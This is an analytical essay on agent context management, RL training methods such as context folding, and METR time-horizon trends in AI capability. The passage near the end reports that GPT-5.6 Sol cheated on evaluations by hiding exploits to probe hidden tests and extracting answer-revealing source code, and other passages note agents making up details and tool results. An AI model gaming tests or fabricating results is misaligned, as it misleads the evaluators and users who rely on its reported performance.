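Simple retrieval seems to be improving quickly. In one OpenAI test, a model must reproduce the right passage from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. For inputs between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra as a whole to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, so we can't tell from these scores which of the three improved retrieval.

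### Keeping text out of the context

Agents can work around a limited context window by keeping less in it. In compaction, the model summarises its history when the context fills up, and the summary replaces it. An agent can also write notes to files and reread them later, or give part of the task to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only the result.

Summaries lose information. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent whose summary omits why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can instead keep notes across several context windows and search the earlier windows.

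Zeng and colleagues tried several of these methods on the 128K version of their tasks. They also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. For instance, a program can go through every page of a product catalogue and return only the items low in stock.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
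| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each score comes from 75 attempts, so a difference of 2.7 points is only two attempts. The test also disadvantaged compaction, which began at 200,000 tokens for Gemini and GPT-5.2, well above the average length of their attempts without it. Programmatic tool calling is the only method with a clear gain for all three models.

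Sub-agents lowered Opus 4.5's score in this experiment, from 34.0% on its own to 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, which lets it create them. The model sometimes started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and made up some of the details. A harness can offer a way to manage context, but it helps only if the model can use it effectively.

### Context folding, step by step

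RL can directly train a model to manage its own memory, and methods that do this include context folding, MemAgent, MEM1 and ReSum. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave the agent two extra actions, branch and return.

Suppose an agent has to identify a musician from clues about albums and awards. It plans in a main thread, then calls `branch` with an instruction to find artists who released an album in a certain month. The branch can see the main thread. It searches and reads for 15 turns, using 1,500 tokens per turn, then calls `return` with a 200-token message that names two candidates. The harness deletes the 22,500 tokens of searching and leaves the message in the main thread. After ten such branches, the agent has used 225,000 tokens on searching, but the branches' messages take up only about 2,000 tokens in the main thread.

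In symbols, an ordinary agent chooses action a_i given the question q and its full history τ_{<i}. A folding agent chooses it from

π_θ(a_i | q, F(τ_{<i}))

where F removes the inside of every finished branch. If the return message leaves out a fact that matters later, the agent can only get it back by searching again.

Sun, Lu and colleagues found that a reward for the final answer alone did not teach good folding. Agents did too much work in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on in the same branch. The researchers therefore changed the GRPO advantage for token t of attempt i to

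A_{i,t} = (clip(R_i + Q_{i,t}, 0, 1) − mean of the group's R) / (standard deviation of the group's R)

R_i is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Q is usually zero, but it is −1 for failed tool calls and for most main-thread tokens once that thread fills more than half the context window. It is −0.2 throughout any branch that another language model classifies as straying from its subtask.

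If two of eight attempts succeed, tokens in a successful attempt normally get an advantage of about +1.73. Those in a branch that strayed get +1.27, and those in an overlong main thread get −0.58, the same as tokens in a failed attempt. The penalties don't affect failed attempts, because clipping has already set their reward to zero.

The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a 36-billion-parameter model, separately for web research and software tasks. The table shows single-attempt success rates before and after RL. The summary agent compacts its history whenever its context window is full.

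| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32K | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Full history | 327K | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32K, up to ten sessions | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding, ordinary GRPO | 32K, up to ten branches | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, GRPO with penalties | 32K, up to ten branches | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

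On BrowseComp-Plus, folding raised the untrained model's score from 28.6% to 42.0%, so the model could already fold to some extent when prompted. RL with the penalties added another 20 points, about 5 of which came from the penalties themselves. But ordinary GRPO added 16 points to the 32K agent that kept its full history, so much of the improvement did not depend on folding.

The fairest comparison is with the RL-trained agent that had a 327,000-token context window. The folding agent correctly answered 12 more of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, a gain of 8 points, and solved three more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. These margins are small enough to be chance. There is stronger evidence that folding matched the larger window's performance with a tenth of the active context.

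Folding may also be harder to train than these results suggest. *FoldAct* (2025) points out that a summary changes everything the agent sees afterwards, yet the decision to summarise gets only a small part of the training signal. That signal is spread over all the tokens of an attempt, and only a few of them belong to the summary.

### Does RL repair the loss at long range?

The results for the full-history agents are some evidence that RL can't make up for missing context. After RL with a 32K window, the agent still scored about 3 points lower on BrowseComp-Plus and 7 points lower on SWE-bench than the untrained agent with a 327K window. However, this result concerns text that no longer fit in the window, and we can infer little from it about how accurately the agent used the text that did fit.

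The claim that RL leaves long-range accuracy unchanged is plausible but unproven. RL improved the agent with the 327K window, but the agent may only have learned to search better. Sinha and colleagues found that smaller models lose accuracy over a long history even when it contains no errors, but they did not compare the same model before and after RL. Researchers could test the claim directly by running the same retrieval tasks at several fixed lengths before and after an RL run.

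### The same model with two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much context management can matter. The benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores it on how far it gets and how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

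ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize does not give models tools such as code execution by default, so these scores do not measure the gains from programmatic tool calling.

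The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, so greater token use does not explain its higher scores.

An earlier OpenAI experiment helps explain the gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old messages instead of deleting them raised the score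 on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort can't come from a difference in pretraining or RL. But training may partly explain why the Provider Adapter works so well. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, and the harness restores those conditions. A model without that training might gain less, just as DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing from memory files.

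A more elaborate harness can raise scores further. NVIDIA ran Claude Opus 5 in an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The system scored 100% on the public games, while ARC Prize reports about 30% for the model on its own. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to the system, because the reasoning settings and evaluation setup also differed.

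### What pretraining, training and the harness each limit

Pretraining in the strict sense determines very little of this limit. The 300-turn agent would fill an 8,000-token window on its sixth turn. Later next-token training on long documents sets the usable window and, at least in the Nemotron experiment, much of the accuracy at long range. That training usually comes before RL, so an RL run starts with that window and accuracy.

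The harness controls which parts of the history the model can see. Training affects how well the model uses that context, what it writes down, and when it discards the rest. This training need not be RL. In the Nemotron experiment, Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining reduced the share of SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed by filling the 256K context window from 4.1% to 0.6%, with the same SFT in both cases.

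The size of the context window also affects how much RL seems to add. On BrowseComp-Plus, RL raised the full-history agent's score by 16.0 points with a 32K window but by only 6.2 points with a 327K window. Researchers who use a small window could therefore conclude that RL added a new ability when the starting model mainly needed a larger window. Before concluding that a task lies outside the starting model's effective support, they should also sample that model with a larger window or with compaction.

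## Whether the growth in task length sped up with reasoning models

Developers rarely release the checkpoints that would show what RL added to a frontier model, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in the finished systems. In late 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained with RL to think at length before answering. If the length of tasks the best models can complete began to grow faster around then, RL may matter a good deal at the frontier. That wouldn't show that RL added new skills, because halving the rate of fatal errors also roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish.

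### From human working times to a horizon

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time a tester took.

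The model then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time, T₅₀ the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.77, so the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 succeeds on 94% of attempts at eight-minute tasks, 41% at eight-hour tasks and 29% at 16-hour tasks.

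A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon can therefore grow because a model starts to solve tasks it used to fail consistently, or because it becomes more reliable.

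### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The table uses METR's January 2026 estimates, but from the second Opus 4.5 row onwards the values reflect a correction made in March.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
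| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 h | 2.8–12.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, corrected | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that set a record when they came out. In January, it reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019 (growth of about 3.6 times a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7 times) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17 times).

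The three periods overlap, so the 196-day figure also reflects the faster recent growth. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. For the whole series, METR gives an interval only for the older set of tasks, from 162 to 223 days. The two intervals are a day short of overlapping, which is decent evidence of a faster rate. But they account only for the choice of tasks and chance in individual runs, not for the small number of models or the choice of starting year. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

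The starting year matters because progress was slow just before the fast period. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew by only half a doubling in 14 months. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, it doubled six times in about 18 months. A line that starts in 2024 begins at the end of the slow stretch, so some of its steepness could be a return to the old trend, but that can't explain all of it. If GPT-4's horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached just under two hours by the time of Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours.

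### What the new tasks and the March correction changed

In January, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 because METR revised its tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

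The change in the post-2024 figure probably comes from GPT-4o's lower score. GPT-4's lower score can't explain it, because GPT-4 came out before 2024. In METR's comparisons, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software to 5 minutes with the new ones. A line drawn from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 gives one doubling every 113 days with the old estimates and every 93 days with the new ones. This is cruder than METR's fit, but the change is almost the same size as the one METR found, and nearly all of it comes from GPT-4o's lower estimate. Part of GPT-4o's drop came from the new software, which lowered its estimate to 6.0 minutes even on the old tasks, although METR found that the software change had little effect on most models.

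The March correction fixed a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that restrains how far a fitted curve can follow the data. It made the curves of recent models steeper, so their 50% horizons fell by up to about 20% and their 80% horizons rose a little. Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to 12. This hardly affects the evidence for acceleration, since a 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling. (It does matter for the hazard rates discussed earlier. The ratio of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is now about 0.17 rather than 0.09, though for Opus 4.6 it is still about 0.10.)

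### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Anyone can draw a steeper line through the last few points of a series. A better test is whether a curve that bends predicts later models more accurately than a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures, with data up to April 2026:

- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score;
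- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI built the last two indices with item response theory. In the mathematics index, model i answers question j correctly with probability σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)). Here σ is the logistic function, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This method puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

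The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line, which on METR's log scale means a constant doubling time. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third could bend once, at a point chosen from the data. The other five sped up gradually, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff and measured its errors over the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. For METR's series, the first cutoff was January 2024.

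Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across METR's time horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. That increase in slope would shorten a doubling time of 200 days to between 67 and 100 days, which is consistent with METR's figure of 89 days. The result held across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or including every main release from the three largest developers.

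The trend on WeirdML V2 showed no break, and a single straight line predicted it best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on this kind of work. If so, the speed-up covered a narrower range of tasks than the headline suggests. However, the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

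Epoch AI's comparison is stronger evidence against a constant rate than for a break at any particular moment, because several of the gradual curves also predicted well on each measure. The researchers knew the recent history when they chose the candidates, and had already seen reasoning models do well when they included a reasoning split. Testing on held-out models limits overfitting but can't correct for this. The earliest test periods had no reasoning models to fit, so the line for reasoning models rests on even fewer points than the comparison as a whole. The three positive results are also not independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics.

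### How much the models and tasks can bear

The evidence for a speed-up has come from small samples from the start. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. The January trend uses 11 record-setting models. Interpretations of the same data have also changed. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. On those figures, most of the acceleration came in 2025, after the first reasoning models were released.

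Errors in the human times are a smaller problem for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

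An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious, since METR has measured human completion times for so few of them. If its estimates for the rest were all double the true times, Opus 4.5's horizon could be up to twice its correct value while GPT-4o's stayed correct. The doubling time between the two models could then be as long as about 112 days instead of 93. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data.

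### Where METR's scale runs out

A curve's 50% point is hard to locate without many tasks on both sides of it. By early 2026, the best models failed too few tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of 228 tasks take people more than 16 hours, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

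This makes the apparent leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hard to interpret. The central estimate of the horizon more than doubled in ten weeks. But the horizon barely grew if Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, and it doubled more than three times if Opus 4.6 is at the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact. The 80% horizons give this some support, since Opus 4.6 was barely ahead of the older GPT-5.2, at 70 minutes to 66.

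Mythos Preview's result doesn't settle whether growth sped up either. Four months after Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, task length would reach about 13 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 9 hours if every 131 days, and 7.5 hours if every 196 days. METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, excludes only the 7.5-hour projection, and METR doesn't trust its measurements in that range.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the suite still has plenty of room at 80% success instead of 50%. Using the 80% threshold is a reasonable way to extend the series, and it doesn't obviously favour the sceptics. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, more than three times that of Opus 4.6. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the shortage of long tasks affects the 80% figure too, and one model isn't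 enough to establish a trend.

METR (2026) estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. The model sometimes hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, growth from the lower estimate to the higher one would take more than a year, so the range is too wide to help decide between growth rates.

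The evidence that growth sped up is fairly strong through the end of 2025. METR's time horizons had grown faster since 2024 than over the whole series, and two other measures also sped up. The size of the change is much less certain. METR's data seem compatible with a doubling time anywhere from three to four and a half months, and the low end depends a good deal on GPT-4o's revised score. The estimates for early 2026 are consistent with continued fast growth, but they can't show whether the rate rose again.

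### Evidence from later in 2026

METR has since moved to other tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including training a small language model quickly and judging conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, so this is not evidence of a further speed-up. Models did worse on work that needs judgment, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by the models useful.

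*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but this measures what it can do when it has to answer without reasoning first. Like METR's measurements, the estimate is limited by tests that are too easy for the model, since Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used.

Some evidence points to a second acceleration after the one that came with reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers one company and mainly tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually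 slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

Results on real work give a lower horizon and slower growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. This figure is rough because OpenAI's task lengths are themselves estimates and the March horizon is well below the shortest tasks used in the fit. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He finds that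 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's records begin in 2026, so they can't show whether progress on this kind of work sped up when reasoning models arrived.

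## What the faster growth can be attributed to

Even if growth in task length sped up when reasoning models arrived, this counts against a pretraining ceiling only if RL produced the speed-up by teaching the models skills they lacked. Better pretraining or agent data in midtraining could have produced it instead. If the cause was longer reasoning, or tests that resemble the tasks used in RL, then RL may well be responsible but have taught the models less than their time horizons suggest.

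The timing is only weak evidence that RL caused the faster growth. Epoch AI warns that heavier use of RL, more computation per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, but the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 before any reasoning models were on the market, had a horizon of 18 minutes, twice GPT-4o's. Anthropic may have used a lot of RL to train it, but outsiders don't know how much.

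### Longer reasoning and what it costs

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from what RL adds at the same answer length. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assumed that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two, RL's share of the gain would be even smaller than he estimates.

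The reasoning model's accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Let R(n) be its accuracy at n tokens, and let B be the accuracy of the older model, which writes n₀ tokens. Ord splits the total gain at a greater length n₁ into two parts:

R(n₁) − B = [R(n₀) − B] + [R(n₁) − R(n₀)]

R(n₀) − B is the gain from RL at the older model's answer length, and R(n₁) − R(n₀) is the gain from the extra tokens. On MATH Level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's.

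| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares don't measure how much of the gain would have happened without RL. The older model never wrote answers of length n₁, so nobody knows how it would have scored at that length. If the extra length hadn't raised its score, the whole improvement would have depended on RL. Ord says that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. Also, none of the three benchmarks tests agents.

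In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that improving a model through RL also takes a great deal of computation. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much computation to produce the larger gain. Ord thinks such large increases in RL were possible only because it started as a tiny part of the computation used in training, so its contribution to progress should soon slow. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that Ord's estimate relies on a few points read off charts, and that better algorithms can make RL much more efficient.

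Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Ord about what rising costs mean. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task takes more tokens even if the model uses no more on each part of it. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model costs $5 on a one-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour task. The model's cost is eight times higher on the longer task, but still 5% of the person's. Greenblatt would credit a gain to inference scaling only if the model's cost rose as a fraction of the human cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling, though his graphs use invented data. He makes an exception for some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

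METR's early data give him some support. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have cost. Most models also stopped improving well before using their full token budgets, so running older models for longer probably would not have produced the later horizons. However, these findings don't show whether the cost relative to a person was rising.

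Greenblatt's argument makes it less likely that longer reasoning explains the whole speed-up, but it doesn't show that RL was the cause. Better pretraining could also let a model complete larger tasks at the same relative cost. Epoch AI claims that RL let models do many METR tasks that they could not do before with any amount of computation per answer. That would be strong evidence against the effective-support reading of the ceiling, but Epoch AI does not support the claim with repeated sampling.

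### Models with the same or a similar base

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning training would be to compare two models with the same pretrained base, only one of which has had that training. Three pairs of models come close to this.

| Pair | Horizon without reasoning training | Horizon with it | Ratio | Is the base shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 9.2 min | 39.2 min | 4.3 | Presumed |
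| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 min | 56 min | 1.9 | Presumed |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Just under 33 min | Just over 35 min | About 1.1 | Yes, according to DeepSeek |

The horizons for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 come from a different selection of tasks, so they are comparable only with each other. The gain is smallest for this pair, which is the only one publicly known to share a base model. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) calls the small difference surprising. R1 also did no better than V3 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

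R1's training clearly improved its programming, but it beat V3 by 30 percentage points on the self-contained problems of LiveCodeBench and by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified. As an agent, it sometimes made up the result of a tool call, issued several commands when told to issue one, or failed to fix its own code after repeated attempts. METR suspects that even basic post-training for agent work would have helped considerably. R1's results therefore suggest that RL on reasoning alone doesn't produce a good agent, but they are weak evidence of what agentic RL can add.

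V3 is an imperfect control because DeepSeek had already distilled some reasoning into it from an R1-series model. METR also spent less than a week adapting its harness to R1, so both models' horizons might have been higher with more work.

OpenAI's models show a much larger gain. o1-preview already had a horizon of 22 minutes, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course website that reproduces METR's original figures. But OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 and GPT-4o share a base, and Kwa and colleagues ran them in different harnesses. GPT-4o used a simple one that runs one command at a time. o1 seemed to struggle with tools and feedback in that harness, so they gave it one that proposes six commands per step, has the model score each one twice, and runs the best. They also spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting the harness for o1. Some of the fourfold gain may come from the adapted harness.

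GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a very large model without reasoning training. Commentators on METR's data put its time horizon at 30 to 40 minutes, close to o1's. If that is right, a larger pretrained model gained about as much over GPT-4o as a reasoning model did. The comparison is rough, though, because METR tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 on reasoning written by other models.

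### Better pretraining, agent data and harnesses

GPT-4.5 is one sign that pretrained models were still improving while developers scaled up RL. Another is Epoch AI's report that models are rapidly getting better at problems they must solve in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. RL does not seem to be driving this trend. Ord thinks that the computation used for pretraining has stopped growing, which would make better pretraining a less likely cause of the speed-up. But developers can also improve a base model with better data or more efficient training, so pretraining could still be improving even if he is right.

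Agent data in midtraining clearly matters in open models such as K2-Horizon. Its contribution at the frontier is harder to judge because the developers of the models that set METR's records have not released checkpoints from before and after midtraining.

Harnesses explain little of the growth in METR's series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks in the old evaluation software and its replacement. The change lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the thirtyfold growth from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 in the old software. A harness that preserves reasoning and manages context can matter far more, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but it affects METR's trend only to the extent that METR uses one.

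### Tests that resemble the training tasks

RL works best when a program can check the result, and Epoch AI notes that the measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but developers can train on tasks of the same kind. If they did, the faster growth would still be evidence that RL works, but it would be a poor guide to progress on work that is harder to score.

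Kwa and colleagues tested something close to this by counting how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as limited resources or a changing environment. After accounting for task length, models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from January 2023 to May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks. All of the tasks were scored automatically, though, and none had more than eight of the features, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

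### What changed in the transcripts

Kwa and colleagues read records of individual attempts to find out why the horizons had grown longer. They credit the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. Someone who thinks RL teaches new skills can cite the last three as evidence, but a defender of the ceiling can reply that the pretrained models could already do all four some of the time.

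The examples fit both views too. Kwa and colleagues describe an attempt in which GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and gave up after many failed repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also botched a file, but then dropped its approach and rewrote the whole file. Language models could already rewrite files, but recognising when to do so might be a new skill. In another attempt, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed in 1972 when the task asked for the tallest building in the world in that year. o1-preview understood the question, but GPT-4o might also have understood it on another try.

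The transcripts also don't show a close link between these improvements and reasoning training. Kwa and colleagues first saw better recovery from mistakes in GPT-4o, which came out before reasoning models. R1 recovered poorly despite its reasoning training. Faulty reasoning accounted for about the same share of the failures they classified in o1 (7 of 32) as in GPT-4 (6 of 31), though o1's failures came from harder tasks.

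### Why a rising horizon can't rule out a ceiling

Each new pretrained model may have a higher ceiling than the last. Suppose that, with enough attempts, one pretrained model could complete tasks of up to 4 hours and its successor could complete tasks of up to 40 hours. If RL gives the first model a horizon of 1 hour and the second a horizon of 10 hours, the horizon grows tenfold even though neither model exceeds what its own pretraining made possible.

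The growth does rule out any fixed ceiling below the task lengths already reached, so anyone who claimed in 2024 that pretraining on text would always limit models to tasks of a few minutes was wrong. But the ceiling claim in this debate is about how far each model can get beyond its own pretrained starting point. Evidence against it would have to come from giving the same pretrained model increasing amounts of RL and checking whether the starting model could match its new successes in repeated attempts.

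The step from o1 to o3 may be the closest public example of growth from additional RL. Ord puts o3's RL training at about ten times o1's, and METR originally estimated their time horizons at 94 and 39 minutes, respectively. More RL on the same base model could explain that growth, but OpenAI has not said whether o1 and o3 share a base model, and METR did not test the base model itself.

A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. The horizon could stop growing because RL had brought out everything the pretrained model could do, because further RL cost too much, as Ord expects, or because developers ran out of suitable training tasks. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to keep the base model fixed and check whether better rewards, new tasks or more computation restarted the growth.
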